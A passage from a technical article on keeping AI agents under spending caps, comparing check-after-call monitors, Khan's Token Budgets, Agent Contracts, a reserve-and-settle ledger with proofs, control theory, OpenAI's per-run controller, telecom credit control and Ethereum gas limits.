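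For this bound, a call counts as in flight until its cost reaches the monitor, even if the agent already has the result. This makes a difference when the monitor reads costs from a billing page instead of the provider's replies. The accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls an hour, so with a billing page that lagged by ten minutes, at least 2,500 calls would have been missing from the monitor's total at any time after the loop's first ten minutes.

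The check after each call exactly enforces the rule "never issue a call once recorded spending has reached the cap". Only issuing a call can break this rule, so the monitor can be both sound and transparent. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, makes the same distinction for AI safeguards in general. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, so its policy governs which actions the system may take and does not guarantee that the world stays in a given state. Similarly, the monitor controls when the agent stops buying, but the final total also depends on purchases already under way.

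The overshoot matters more when a call is large relative to the cap. A call with a maximum cost of $0.30 is 30% of a $1.00 cap but 0.03% of a $1,000 cap. For a runaway agent, a late check may be almost as good as an exact one. With ten calls of about $3 each in flight, a $500 cap would have stopped the accounting agent at around $530.

### Agent Contracts and protection across several calls

In Ye and Tan's framework, a contract specifies an agent's task, tools, success criteria and a budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls, time or dollars. Prompts tell the agent how much budget it has left, which may help but does not guarantee compliance. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent when a budget runs out. Ye and Tan acknowledge that contracts cannot stop a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, because token use is unknown until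 the call returns. Contracts can stop later calls, so Ye and Tan describe the main benefit as "multi-call protection".

In the case that opens their paper, two agents in a team of four kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. No single call caused that bill, and a check after each call would have ended the loop under almost any cap the owners might have set.

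Ye and Tan rate how well their monitor can enforce each type of limit. They give "full" to limits on iterations and calls and "approximate" to cost ceilings, which agrees with the derivation above. They also give "full" to limits on duration, because the monitor checks the elapsed time before each action. That rating is too generous, since an action that starts one second before the deadline can finish long after it, as in Basin and colleagues' delivery example. The "full" rating for token budgets across several calls likewise holds only if the budget is a threshold for stopping rather than a ceiling on the total.

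One of Ye and Tan's experiments shows this kind of overshoot. Three AI agents, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter, worked through 50 topics, each with its own share of a common token budget. In one trial, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000, an overshoot of 40%. If the monitor checked after every call and the calls ran one at a time, the last call must have used more than 16,000 tokens. Ye and Tan still report zero violations of their conservation law, which requires the agents' budgets to add up to no more than the common budget. As they test it, the law applies to the tokens allotted to the agents, so an agent can exceed its own budget without violating it.

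Their best-known result does not measure the effect of a token cap, because the cap never stopped an agent in the experiment. On 70 programming problems, agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without a contract, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contract included a budget of 50,000 tokens, but the published mean and variance imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000, since a single larger one would have pushed the variance above the reported figure. The savings must have come from the contract's other limits, which included a maximum of three rounds of revision instead of six, and from its prompts, which told the agents how much they had used.

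### Five existing controls against refusal before the call

Khan compared five existing kinds of control with his own library, Token Budgets, which estimates the maximum cost of a call and refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget. He tested them on a case from his catalogue of overruns, in which an agent keeps retrying a step that fails. He ran the task 30 times with each control, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02.

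Three of the five controls, from the open-source agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limit steps instead of money. The other two track dollars but check only after a call returns. One is a cost callback, a small function that runs after every call, and the other is the budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards calls to model providers. All five exceeded the cap in 30 out of 30 runs, while Khan's library exceeded it in none.

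A separate test used a cap of $0.0054, three cheaper models and ten runs per combination. The table gives mean spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1395% | no run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback, after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
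| LiteLLM budget, after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets, simulated in Python | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Token Budgets, Rust library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step limits performed worst. CrewAI's limit of five iterations kept spending at 80% of the cap with GPT-4o mini but allowed almost 14 times the cap with Claude Haiku. With Llama, repeated malformed tool calls ended the runs in errors before they reached the limit. Khan does not present step limits as spending controls, but he included them because his catalogue shows developers using them that way.

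The two controls that check after each call exceeded the cap, as expected from the bound. On Claude Haiku, both ended at $0.00906, which is $0.00366 over the cap. If the agent made one call at a time, the call that crossed the cap must have cost more than $0.00366, or over two-thirds of the cap. The excess looks large because the cap is so small. On a $1.00 cap, the same excess would have been less than 0.4% of the cap.

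Khan's library never exceeded a cap in this test, but its 0% result on Claude Haiku means it refused every call, so the agent did no work. In a related test without a cap, the same model stopped by itself after three steps, having spent 66% of what the cap had allowed. The library overestimated the cost so much that it blocked a task the budget could have covered.

The same may have happened in the main comparison. Khan reports that in a later test of this task, at the prices of a Sonnet model, the estimate for one call was 6.06 times a $0.0054 cap, or about $0.033. He prints a dollar figure one tenth of that, which is inconsistent with both the ratio and his library's refusal of all the calls. If the library used a similar estimate in the main comparison, the estimate for a single call would have exceeded the $0.02 cap, and the score of 0 out of 30 would mean only that the agent never started.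 A fair comparison would count completed work as well as overshoots.

The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be, because Khan set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero, and the runs were nearly identical. He says a cautious reader should count each control as one observation. He puts more weight on a second experiment with 160 runs at four temperatures on two models, in which his library never exceeded the cap and never refused a call it should have allowed.

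Khan also tested his library against Agent Contracts and describes both as refusing calls in advance, but Ye and Tan describe a monitor that checks after each action. In one of these tests, Agent Contracts' wrapper for model calls failed on every run, so Khan used the Agent Contracts data types and enforced the cap with his own code. That test can't show what Agent Contracts does when it works as intended.

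In Khan's results, the Python simulation of his Rust library also checked before each call, but its cruder estimate was too low for Claude Haiku and Llama, and it went over the cap by 68% and 53%. A four-line Python counter that used the Rust library's estimate matched the library and never went over the cap in 30 runs. For a single agent, then, checking before the call works only as well as the estimate behind it, and the rest of the library does not help enforce the cap.

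## Reserving the most a call can cost and settling afterwards

A monitor can keep spending under a cap without knowing each call's exact cost in advance if it counts every unfinished call at its maximum cost. Before the agent issues a call, the monitor reserves the most that call can cost. When the call returns, the monitor settles the reservation by replacing it with the actual cost and returning the difference to the budget.

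### The admission rule and its ledger

Let B be the cap, S the total cost of all settled calls, R the sum of all open reservations and m the maximum of the proposed call. The monitor allows the call if and only if

S + R + m ≤ B

To apply this rule, the monitor keeps a small ledger with four operations:

```
start:  S = 0, holds = {}, blocked = false
        R always means the sum of all holds

reserve(call, m):
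    if blocked or S + R + m > B: refuse the call
    otherwise: holds[call] = m, and issue the call

settle(call, cost):
    h = holds[call]
    remove holds[call]
    S = S + cost
    if cost > h: block()

release(call):        # only if the call certainly cost nothing
    remove holds[call]

block():
    blocked = true    # no further calls in this run
```

The test and the new hold in `reserve` must be atomic, so that no other operation can run between them. `release` is for calls that the provider rejected before doing any work. If the monitor cannot determine whether a call cost anything, it must keep the hold.

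The table follows the agent with the $1.00 cap as it proposes several calls at once.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue 1 | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| issue 2 | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| issue 3 | $0.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| call 4 proposed, refused | $0.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| return 1 ($0.10) | $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| call 4 proposed again, issued | $0.10 | $0.90 | $1.00 |
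| return 2 ($0.30) | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| return 3 ($0.10) | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.80 |
| return 4 ($0.10) | $0.60 | $0.00 | $0.60 |

The monitor refuses call 4 at first because the sum would reach $1.20. After call 1 settles for $0.10, the other $0.20 of its reservation is free again, and call 4 brings the sum to exactly the $1.00 cap.

### Why the cap holds

The following proof is a derivation from the rule, not a published theorem. It assumes that no call costs more than its maximum.

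1. At the start, S + R is zero.
2. `reserve` raises S + R by m, but only if the result is at most B.
3. `settle` removes a hold h and adds a cost of at most h, so S + R stays the same or falls.
4. `release` lowers S + R, and `block` does not change it.
5. S + R is therefore never above B.
6. At any moment, the agent's owner owes S for the settled calls and at most R for the open ones, so the debt is never above B either.

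The proof holds for any number of open calls, returning in any order. It also covers charges not yet reported to the monitor, because the reservation stays in place until the monitor receives the cost.

In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the monitor enforces the rule that S + R never exceeds B, which is stricter than the cap. Only an issue event can break this rule, because a return event can't raise the sum. A monitor can therefore enforce the rule soundly and transparently, which no monitor can do for the cap itself.

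### Why no sound monitor can allow more

A limit of three calls also keeps the agent under $1.00, so soundness alone is not a reason to prefer reservations. Their advantage is that no sound monitor can be more permissive. The proof of this second property is also a derivation.

Suppose a monitor allows a call with maximum cost m when S + R + m > B, where R is the sum of the maximum costs of all open calls. The monitor can no longer prevent any of these calls from returning, and each may cost its maximum. If they all do, the total is S + R + m, which exceeds the cap, so the monitor is not sound.

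The trace alone determines S and R, so it doesn't matter how the other monitor tracks spending. After any given trace, every sound monitor must refuse each call that the reservation rule refuses. By induction on the events in a run, the reservation rule therefore allows every run that any sound monitor allows.

The rule can still let an agent spend money badly. It serves calls in the order the agent proposes them, so an agent that spends $0.80 on useless searches cannot make a ninth call, even a useful one. A monitor that refused useless searches would let the agent get more done, but it would need a way to identify them.

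The second proof rests on several assumptions that the first does not need:

- **The open calls can all reach their maxima together.** Suppose a database charges $0.20 to open a session, which the first query pays, and $0.10 for each query. Either of two simultaneous queries might cost $0.30, but together they cost at most $0.40. If $0.50 is left, the reservation rule allows only one of them, while a monitor that knew the tariff could safely allow both.
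- **The monitor cannot cut calls off.** If it could stop a call and its charges at $0.10, it would only have to reserve $0.10.
- **The call maximum is a price that the call can really reach.** If the monitor reserves $0.60 for calls that never cost more than $0.30, the cap still holds, but the monitor refuses calls that a better-informed one could allow, as Khan's library did.

### The same rule in control theory

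Engineers faced this problem in factories before it arose in AI agents. A controller can decide when a machine starts but not when it breaks down. Basin and colleagues note that control theory commonly classifies events in a similar way to theirs. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes the theory they founded for such systems. A supervisor watches the events so far and may disable some of the next ones, but it cannot disable uncontrollable events such as a breakdown or a lost message.

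Let L be the set of all traces that can occur, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events and K a non-empty set of acceptable traces that also contains every beginning of its members. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can confine the system to exactly K if and only if K is controllable:

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

A set K of acceptable traces is controllable if, whenever a trace in K can continue with an uncontrollable event, the longer trace is also in K. For a spending cap, the uncontrollable events are the return events, and K contains the traces that never exceed the cap. This K is not controllable, because a return event can take a trace over the cap.

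If K is not controllable, it still contains a largest controllable set, the supremal controllable sublanguage. This set exists because any union of controllable sets is controllable, so the union of all controllable subsets of K is the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham call it the "minimally restrictive" approximation to K because it keeps all the restrictions in K and adds as few as possible.

For a spending cap, the supremal controllable sublanguage is the set of traces in which S + R never exceeds B. The first proof shows that this set is controllable, because no return event leads out of it. The second shows that every controllable subset of K lies within it. So the reservation rule is a special case of a general construction from the 1980s.

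The general theory also offers a way to compute the rule instead of guessing it. The abstract of Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterises the set as the largest fixpoint of an operator, which means the largest set that the operator leaves unchanged. If finite automata can describe the languages involved, repeated application of the operator to K reaches this set after finitely many rounds. In the running example, each round removes the traces from which a single return event could lead to something already excluded:

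| Round | Example of a state that this round excludes | A return at $0.30 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 settled, one call open | $1.20 settled, over the cap |
| 2 | $0.60 settled, two calls open | the state excluded in round 1 |
| 3 | $0.30 settled, three calls open | the state excluded in round 2 |
| 4 | nothing settled, four calls open | the state excluded in round 3 |

Four rounds are enough because four calls at $0.30 each exceed the $1.00 cap, whatever the agent has already spent. The remaining states are those in which settled spending plus $0.30 for each open call is at most $1.00, which is the admission rule.

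Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best supervisor may not exist when their model is extended to include communication delays or simultaneous events. A single monitor that handles events one at a time avoids this problem.

They also consider supervisors that must always leave the system a way to complete its task. The reservation rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a report needs four searches and is worthless without all of them. The monitor may let the agent spend $0.30 on each of the first three and then refuse the fourth. To prevent this, a supervisor would in effect have to reserve the maximum for the whole task, which is $1.20. That is more than the cap, so it would have to refuse even the first search.

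### What the rule costs

Suppose the agent makes its calls one at a time and each costs the usual $0.10. The monitor allows the eighth call, because $0.70 + $0.30 is exactly $1.00. With $0.80 settled, it refuses the ninth, because $0.80 + $0.30 is $1.10. The ninth and tenth calls would usually have fitted within the cap. The remaining $0.20 is stranded budget, money that the agent has not spent but cannot use. The limit of three calls would have stranded $0.70.

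When no calls are in flight, R is zero and the monitor refuses a call only if S + m > B. Rearranged, this gives

B − S < m

The stranded budget is therefore always less than the most one call can cost. In the running example, it is at most $0.29 in whole cents. Like the overshoot of a late check, it matters less under a larger cap. The agent may also be able to spend it on something cheaper. With $0.20 left, the monitor would still allow a bank transfer of $0.15 or a query to a service that never charges more than $0.20.

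Several calls running at once can tie up most of the budget. Three open calls reserve $0.90 of the $1.00, leaving too little for a fourth. If all three return at the usual price, $0.60 goes back to the budget. If the agent can wait, it makes sense for the monitor to delay the fourth call rather than refuse it.

The rule also limits how many calls the agent can run at once. With nothing spent, the agent can run three calls at once, although ten at the usual price would fit under the cap. Once it has spent more than $0.40, it can run only one at a time. Work slows down as the budget runs out, even if every call turns out to be cheap.

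### OpenAI's per-run controller

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), a developer guide published in August, applies this rule to model calls made through the Responses API, the interface programs use to query OpenAI's models. The guide includes working code for a controller that gives each run its own budget, with operations to reserve, settle and block. Its example runs the controller on a made-up support ticket, with made-up prices and a stand-in for the real API.

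The ticket asks when an order will arrive and has a budget of $0.02. The model charges per token, and the price depends on the kind of token:

| Kind of token | Price per million | Tokens in the first call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $4 | 300 | $0.0012 |
| Input read from a cache | $2 | 400 | $0.0008 |
| Input written to a cache | $8 | 500 | $0.0040 |
| Output | $20 | 200 | $0.0040 |
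| Total | | 1,400 | $0.0100 |

The controller learns this breakdown only when the reply arrives. Before the call, it knows that the input has 1,200 tokens, because it asks the API to count them, and that the reply may have at most 250, because it sets that limit itself. It therefore prices all the input at the highest input rate and assumes a reply of full length:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

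The call can cost at most $0.0146, which fits within the $0.02 budget, so the controller reserves that amount and sends the request. The reply costs $0.0100, and the controller returns the other $0.0046 to the budget. The program then requests a second version of the reply. The controller refuses because it would need to reserve another $0.0146 and only $0.0100 is left, although a second reply at the same price would have used up the budget exactly. Half of the budget goes unused because the cap is little more than the maximum cost of one call.

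If the provider bills more input than it counted and the charge exceeds the reservation, the controller removes the reservation, records the full charge and blocks the run. Suppose the provider billed the first call for 2,000 input tokens, all written to the cache, and 250 output tokens, for a total of $0.0210. The controller would record that charge, although it is $0.001 over the budget, and allow no further calls.

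However, if the reported usage exceeds a configured limit, the controller does not calculate the cost. With 1,000 output tokens instead of 200, the first call would have cost $0.0260. The controller would reject the report as uncertain, block the run and leave the $0.0146 reservation in place, so the ledger would show less than the owner owes.

The controller has no operation for releasing a reservation. If a request fails after the program has sent it, the reservation stays and the run ends. An incomplete reply, such as one cut off at the 250-token limit, also ends the run, but the controller records its cost if the usage report is valid.

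OpenAI lists many charges that the budget does not cover. Tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, can cost extra for each call, so an agent that uses web search heavily could exceed $0.02 while its ledger shows money left. The list also includes storage, regional prices, higher rates for long inputs, streamed replies, requests that run in the background and special terms for individual accounts. Separately, the lock that makes `reserve` atomic works only within one running program.

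### Reservations below the maximum

Many systems reserve an expected cost instead of a maximum. In an example from the documentation of Cycles, a budget tool for agents, the agent reserves an estimated 100 units for a task, the task uses 63, and the tool returns the other 37. Unlike the reservation in the ledger above, the 100 units are only an estimate, and the documentation notes that retries can use more than an optimistic one. The documentation promises "deterministic budget enforcement", but its explanation of the method does not say what happens to the cap when a task exceeds its estimate.

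The possible overshoot is easy to derive. Suppose the monitor reserves r for each call, and a call can cost up to m, which is more than r. When the agent issues its last call, settled spending and all reservations together are at most B. If k calls are open at that moment, each can exceed its reservation by m − r, so

final total ≤ B + k · (m − r)

The table shows the effect of different reservations on the running example.

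| Reserved per call | Most calls open at once | Highest possible total | Total at the usual price, one call at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.20 | 5 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| $0.30 | 3 | $1.00 | $0.80 |

Reserving the usual price of each call lets the agent use its whole budget when calls cost the usual amount, but ten simultaneous calls can then cost three times the cap. Blocking the run after the first expensive call returns does not help, because the other nine are already under way. If r is zero, the formula gives B + k · m, which is essentially the bound for a monitor that checks only after each call. Raising the reservation brings the monitor closer to enforcing the cap but leaves more of the budget unused.

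Payment cards have long worked with estimates of this kind. When a guest checks in, a hotel typically asks the card's bank to hold an estimated amount, which reduces the credit available for other purchases until the hotel submits the final bill. In American restaurants, the hold often covers only the meal, and the restaurant later submits a larger amount that includes the tip. The cardholder pays the larger amount even though it exceeds the hold, much as in a ledger that books every charge in full.

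### Prepaid phone credit

Charging prepaid mobile customers is a harder version of the agent's problem, because a phone call has no natural maximum price and nobody knows in advance how long a customer will talk or how much data they will use. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019) sets out an internet standard, RFC 8506, for charging these customers in real time. It defines credit control as checking whether credit is available, reserving it, deducting what the customer used and refunding the rest.

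The standard solves the problem by reserving credit in portions. Suppose a customer has $1.00 of credit and data costs $0.10 per megabyte.

1. Before the service starts, the network equipment asks a credit server for permission. The server reserves $0.30 and grants 3 megabytes.
2. When the customer has used them, the equipment reports the usage and asks for more. The server deducts $0.30 and reserves the next portion.
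3. After three such portions, $0.10 is left. The server grants 1 megabyte and marks it as the last.
4. When that is gone, the equipment ends the service. The server can also tell it to redirect the customer to a page for buying more credit, or to restrict access to certain services.

If the customer stops earlier, the server refunds the unused part of the current portion. In this example, the customer can use the full $1.00, whereas the agent had to stop at $0.80, because the network can end the service between two megabytes but the agent's monitor can't stop a search query halfway.

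The standard applies the worst-case principle when a price is about to change. If the price of data will soon rise from $0.10 to $0.20 per megabyte, the server should assume the customer will use the whole grant after the change. With $1.00 of credit, it can grant only 5 megabytes. A customer who uses them all before the change pays $0.50, half of what the server reserved. To avoid this, Bertz and colleagues recommend separate grants for use before and after the change.

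Parallel reservations can also leave credit unused. Suppose a customer uses two services, one at $1.00 per megabyte and the other at $0.50, and the server reserves $0.50 for each. If the customer uses only the first service, its reservation runs out after half a megabyte while the other $0.50 goes unused. The standard therefore lets services draw on a common pool, with a multiplier to convert each service's megabytes into pool units. With multipliers of 10 and 5, the two grants of 0.5 and 1 megabytes form a pool of 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 10 units. The customer can then use a full megabyte of the first service, which takes all 10 units and costs $1.00.

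The standard also permits a balance check without a reservation, but states that the credit may be gone by the time the charge arrives. A reservation doesn't fully prevent overspending either, because the equipment may report more usage than it was granted if it measures in large blocks or cuts the service off late. The server must deduct the full amount used, so any excess on the last portion overdraws the customer's credit.

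### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum, a public network whose computers run programs for anyone who pays, discards a program's result if the estimate of the computation it needs is too low. The network measures computation in units called gas. ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees* explains that the computers cannot in general know how much gas a program needs without running it. The sender of a transaction therefore states the most gas it may use. Each operation uses some of that gas, and the sender gets back whatever is left, according to Blockchain Academy's *Gas Cost in Ethereum*.

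If the gas runs out before the program finishes, the program stops, so unlike a card hold, the limit can't be exceeded even if the estimate was wrong. The network undoes everything the program changed, but the sender still pays for the work. MetaMask's *Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?* explains that the computers had to execute the transaction whether or not it succeeded.

This certainty can be expensive. Suppose a transaction needs 100,000 units of gas and the sender allows only 80,000. The transaction fails, and the sender still pays for 80,000 units. Retrying with a sufficient limit uses another 100,000, so the low estimate nearly doubles the cost. Bukov and Melnik (2021), in *Gas refunds on reverts*, objected that users pay for the discarded changes as if the network had kept them. They proposed refunding the fee for those changes while still charging for data access,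 but the proposal has stalled.

The output limit in OpenAI's controller works similarly. It stops the model after 250 tokens, so a reply that needed 400 costs no more than the reservation but is cut off. Unlike the sender of a failed transaction, the agent's owner gets the partial text. If the program then requests the whole reply again with a higher limit, the owner pays for the first 250 tokens twice.

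## Finding an upper bound on the cost of a call

A reservation keeps an agent under its cap only if the call can't cost more than the monitor reserved. The monitor therefore needs a maximum cost for every call, and how it finds one depends on what determines the price. The prices in this table are invented.

| What sets the price | Example | Call maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee | A search query at $0.10 | $0.10 |
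| The arguments of the request | 15 company records at $0.02 each | $0.30 |
| The length of the input and output | A model reads 40,000 tokens at $4 per million and writes at most 7,000 at $20 per million | $0.30 |
| What happens while the call runs | A cloud job at $0.02 a minute | none, unless something stops the job |

When a call has a fixed fee or its arguments set the price, as with a bank transfer, the monitor can determine the exact cost in advance. A request for "all matching companies" belongs in the last row unless the service lets the caller limit the number of results.

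For a model call, the monitor counts the input, prices it at the highest input rate and assumes the reply will be the maximum length, as OpenAI's controller does. The call in the table can cost at most $0.16 for input and $0.14 for output.

### Calls that need an imposed limit

A time limit caps the cost of a cloud job billed by running time. At $0.02 a minute, a job that the provider stops after 15 minutes costs at most $0.30. The limit has to end the job itself, because a timeout in the agent's own software often only stops the agent from waiting. OpenAI warns that a request may keep running after the program that sent it has timed out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under resource limits, budgets the running time and processor time of the programs an agent starts, and reserves a maximum before an operation begins.

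Some services accept a price ceiling with the request, like Ethereum's gas limit, and the ceiling is then the call maximum.

The cost of searches that a model runs on the provider's servers is harder to limit, because the model may search several times during a single call that the monitor checks. Each search can also add model tokens on top of its fee, as OpenAI's web search can. The monitor can calculate a maximum only if there are limits on the number of searches and the amount of text they bring in. If the provider offers no such limits, the developer can turn off the built-in search and give the agent a separate search tool, so that every query passes through the monitor.

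A sub-agent makes an unknown number of calls of its own, so to enforce a cap, the monitor should give the sub-agent its own budget and treat that budget as the maximum cost of the call. Forecasts help with planning but do not supply a maximum. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that token use on the same task can differ by more than a factor of ten between runs, and presents a method that updates its forecast as a run proceeds. In a replay of recorded runs, a policy based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while completing as many runs.

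If nobody can limit the cost of a call, the monitor has to refuse it. A developer in *How are you enforcing hard spending limits on agents in production?*, a thread on the forum of the agent-software company LangChain, describes a system that estimates the worst-case cost of an agent's whole plan before anything runs, multiplying the price of a step by the number of items it covers. The system runs plans that fit within the cap and refuses those that don't. If it can't bound a plan's cost, it asks a person instead of refusing the plan. Approval doesn't limit the cost, so the cap is guaranteed only if the person also sets a maximum.

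The developer prefers to check the whole plan because stopping midway can leave a payment made but not reconciled. However, a plan may loop over a list the agent has not retrieved yet. A monitor that checks each call just before it runs can count the items on that list and so bound some calls that a plan check cannot.

### The assumptions behind Khan's cap theorem

Khan proves that his library keeps an agent under its cap if several assumptions hold. Let cᵢ be the cost of call i, rᵢ its reservation and B₀ the cap. The theorem states:

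Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B₀

When the library returns unused money, the second inequality holds if rᵢ means what is left of each reservation after the refund, not the amount first reserved. In the running example, eight calls in a row reserve $0.30 each, or $2.40 in total, but spend only $0.80 under a $1.00 cap.

One assumption is that the numbers are small enough for the computer to store, which is true for any budget below about $92 trillion. The other four assumptions can fail in practice.

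Khan's default estimator starts from the number of bytes in the request. A token normally covers at least one byte, so the byte count is a safe upper limit on the number of tokens in text the monitor can see. It can be too low if the provider also bills for text that the provider adds, for example when expanding tool descriptions. The largest undercount Khan found was a factor of 1.88, on nested descriptions of tool inputs. If the provider billed 1.88 times the 40,000 input tokens in the table, the call could cost $0.44 instead of $0.30. Khan's estimator for Anthropic's models doubles its count, which would cover this case with about 6% to spare.

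Changes to a model can also make an estimate too low. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, many older Claude models dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep it, and it is billed again as input. An estimator that counts only the visible conversation would miss this reasoning.

**The provider honours the output limit.** The limit has no effect if it never reaches the provider. Six entries in Khan's catalogue involve frameworks that silently dropped settings meant for the provider. If a framework dropped the limit of 7,000 tokens and the model wrote 25,000, the call in the table would cost $0.66. The monitor should therefore check the final request that the agent's software sends.

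A spending cap that relies on usage reports can be exceeded when those reports are wrong. Khan cites four reports about one framework, Pydantic AI, in which usage data was missing or wrong. He also simulated providers that underreport usage, running 1,000 sessions per setting with a cap of $0.02. When the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded the cap, and the mean excess was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 137.9% on average.

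The ledger can't reveal this error because it contains only the reported costs. In a similar simulation, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the mean excess from 138.0% to 22.9%. Checking that often requires billing data that arrives quickly, but OpenAI's cost reports show only daily totals. The monitor can avoid relying on usage reports by never returning unused money, but in the running example the agent could then make only three calls.

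The upper bound depends on current prices. A monitor with an old price list can reserve too little even if it counts every token correctly. For example, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input rate for text that GPT-5.6 and later models write to a cache, according to an answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Earlier models had no such surcharge. If an agent switched to a newer model but the monitor still used the old price list, it would reserve $0.30 for a call that could cost $0.34. With $0.70 already spent, the total could reach $1.04 instead of $1.00.

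OpenAI's controller records when someone last checked the prices, but according to the guide, this date doesn't prove they are still current. The controller also requires a fixed model name and rejects replies from any other model. This guards against aliases, which are names that a provider can switch to a different model.

### Reasoning tokens and the output limit

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and providers bill for it even if the caller never sees it. According to current provider documentation, these hidden tokens count toward the output limit. Khan claims they don't, so he excludes reasoning models from his theorem.

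According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the output limit covers both reasoning and the final answer. A sample usage report in that guide lists 1,186 output tokens, including 1,024 for reasoning. Anthropic calls its output limit "the hard ceiling on total output", and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes the limit the same way for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. The formula for a model call therefore still works if the monitor reserves the whole output limit at the output price.

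Khan's claim may come from a change in the token limit. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty, writing for OpenAI, explains that the old limit applied to both the tokens the model generated and the tokens the caller received. These numbers differed with the o1 reasoning models, so OpenAI introduced a new setting for the total generated. A program that still estimates cost from the visible answer will underestimate it.

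A partial exception is that some older Claude models can reason between tool calls in a mode where the reasoning budget may exceed the output limit. Anthropic says this budget covers all the reasoning in a turn, which may include several tool calls. AWS's *Extended thinking* gives the token limit in this mode as the model's entire context window of 200,000 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that would cost $4.00. To be safe, a monitor should reserve that amount or block calls that use this mode.

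Khan recommends controlling reasoning costs with reasoning budgets and effort settings instead, but these are weaker than the output limit. Anthropic calls its reasoning budget a target, and models from Claude 4.7 on reject the setting. Those models use effort levels, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance. The highest level does not constrain the depth of reasoning.

Reasoning raises the maximum cost of a call. OpenAI recommends that developers new to reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. With a limit of 25,000, the maximum for the call in the table rises to $0.66, about two-thirds of the $1.00 cap. A limit of 7,000 keeps it at $0.30, but the model may use all 7,000 tokens on reasoning, and the owner then pays $0.30 without getting a visible answer.

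Sometimes the developer can't choose a low limit. According to OpenAI's help page on response length, requests that trigger compaction, which condenses a long conversation, can't have an output limit below 20,000 tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the monitor would have to reserve at least $0.40 for the output alone. A model's defaults can also affect the limit. Anthropic's migration guide advises developers to revisit their output limits when they move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because the newer model reasons by default.

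### The cost of a cautious estimate

Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimator reserved 6.20 times the actual cost on average and 2.51 times at the median. An adaptive version reserved 2.11 times the actual cost at the median. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, lowered the ratio to about 1.0 to 1.1 but added an average of 939 to 1,749 milliseconds to each call.

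The next table applies these ratios to an agent with a $1.00 cap whose calls all cost $0.10.

| Estimator | Ratio | Reserved per call | Most calls at once | Total spent, one call at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, average | 6.20 | $0.620 | 1 | $0.40 |
| Default, median | 2.51 | $0.251 | 3 | $0.80 |
| Adaptive, median | 2.11 | $0.211 | 4 | $0.80 |
| Direct counting, upper figure | 1.10 | $0.110 | 9 | $0.90 |

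The drop from 2.51 to 2.11 probably understates the benefit of the adaptive estimator. Khan also reports that 47.5% of the money reserved by the adaptive estimator was spent, compared with 25.5% for the default. These shares correspond to reserved-to-spent ratios of 2.11 and 3.92, so the 2.51 seems to come from a different set of calls.

The ratio for direct counting seems too close to 1.0 to hold in general, because an exact input count doesn't determine how long the reply will be. In OpenAI's example, the controller has the input count and still reserves 1.46 times the final cost. A ratio near 1.0 is plausible if replies run close to their length limit, if input makes up most of the cost, or if the ratio covers input alone. The delay is also uncertain, since Khan elsewhere gives it as about 700 to 3,900 milliseconds.

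A monitor can avoid much of this delay by starting with the byte count and requesting the provider's token count only if the call would not fit under the cap based on bytes alone. It may still need to add a small margin to the token count, because Anthropic's *Token counting* describes that count as an estimate that can differ slightly from the actual number of input tokens.

Khan also tried different safety margins on the retry task from his catalogue. None of the 75 runs exceeded the cap, even without an extra margin. As the multiplier rose from 1.0 to 3.0, the share of reserved money that the agent spent fell from 60.1% to 30.4%. The larger margins only made the budget harder to use on this task, but one task can't show how much margin others need.

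Khan also added his library to Rig, an agent framework, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a $0.05 cap. The library reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, allowed 22 tasks and refused 18. The agent spent $0.0404, so about a fifth of the budget went unused. Khan projects that all 40 tasks would have cost $0.073 without the cap.

### Reserving a high percentile

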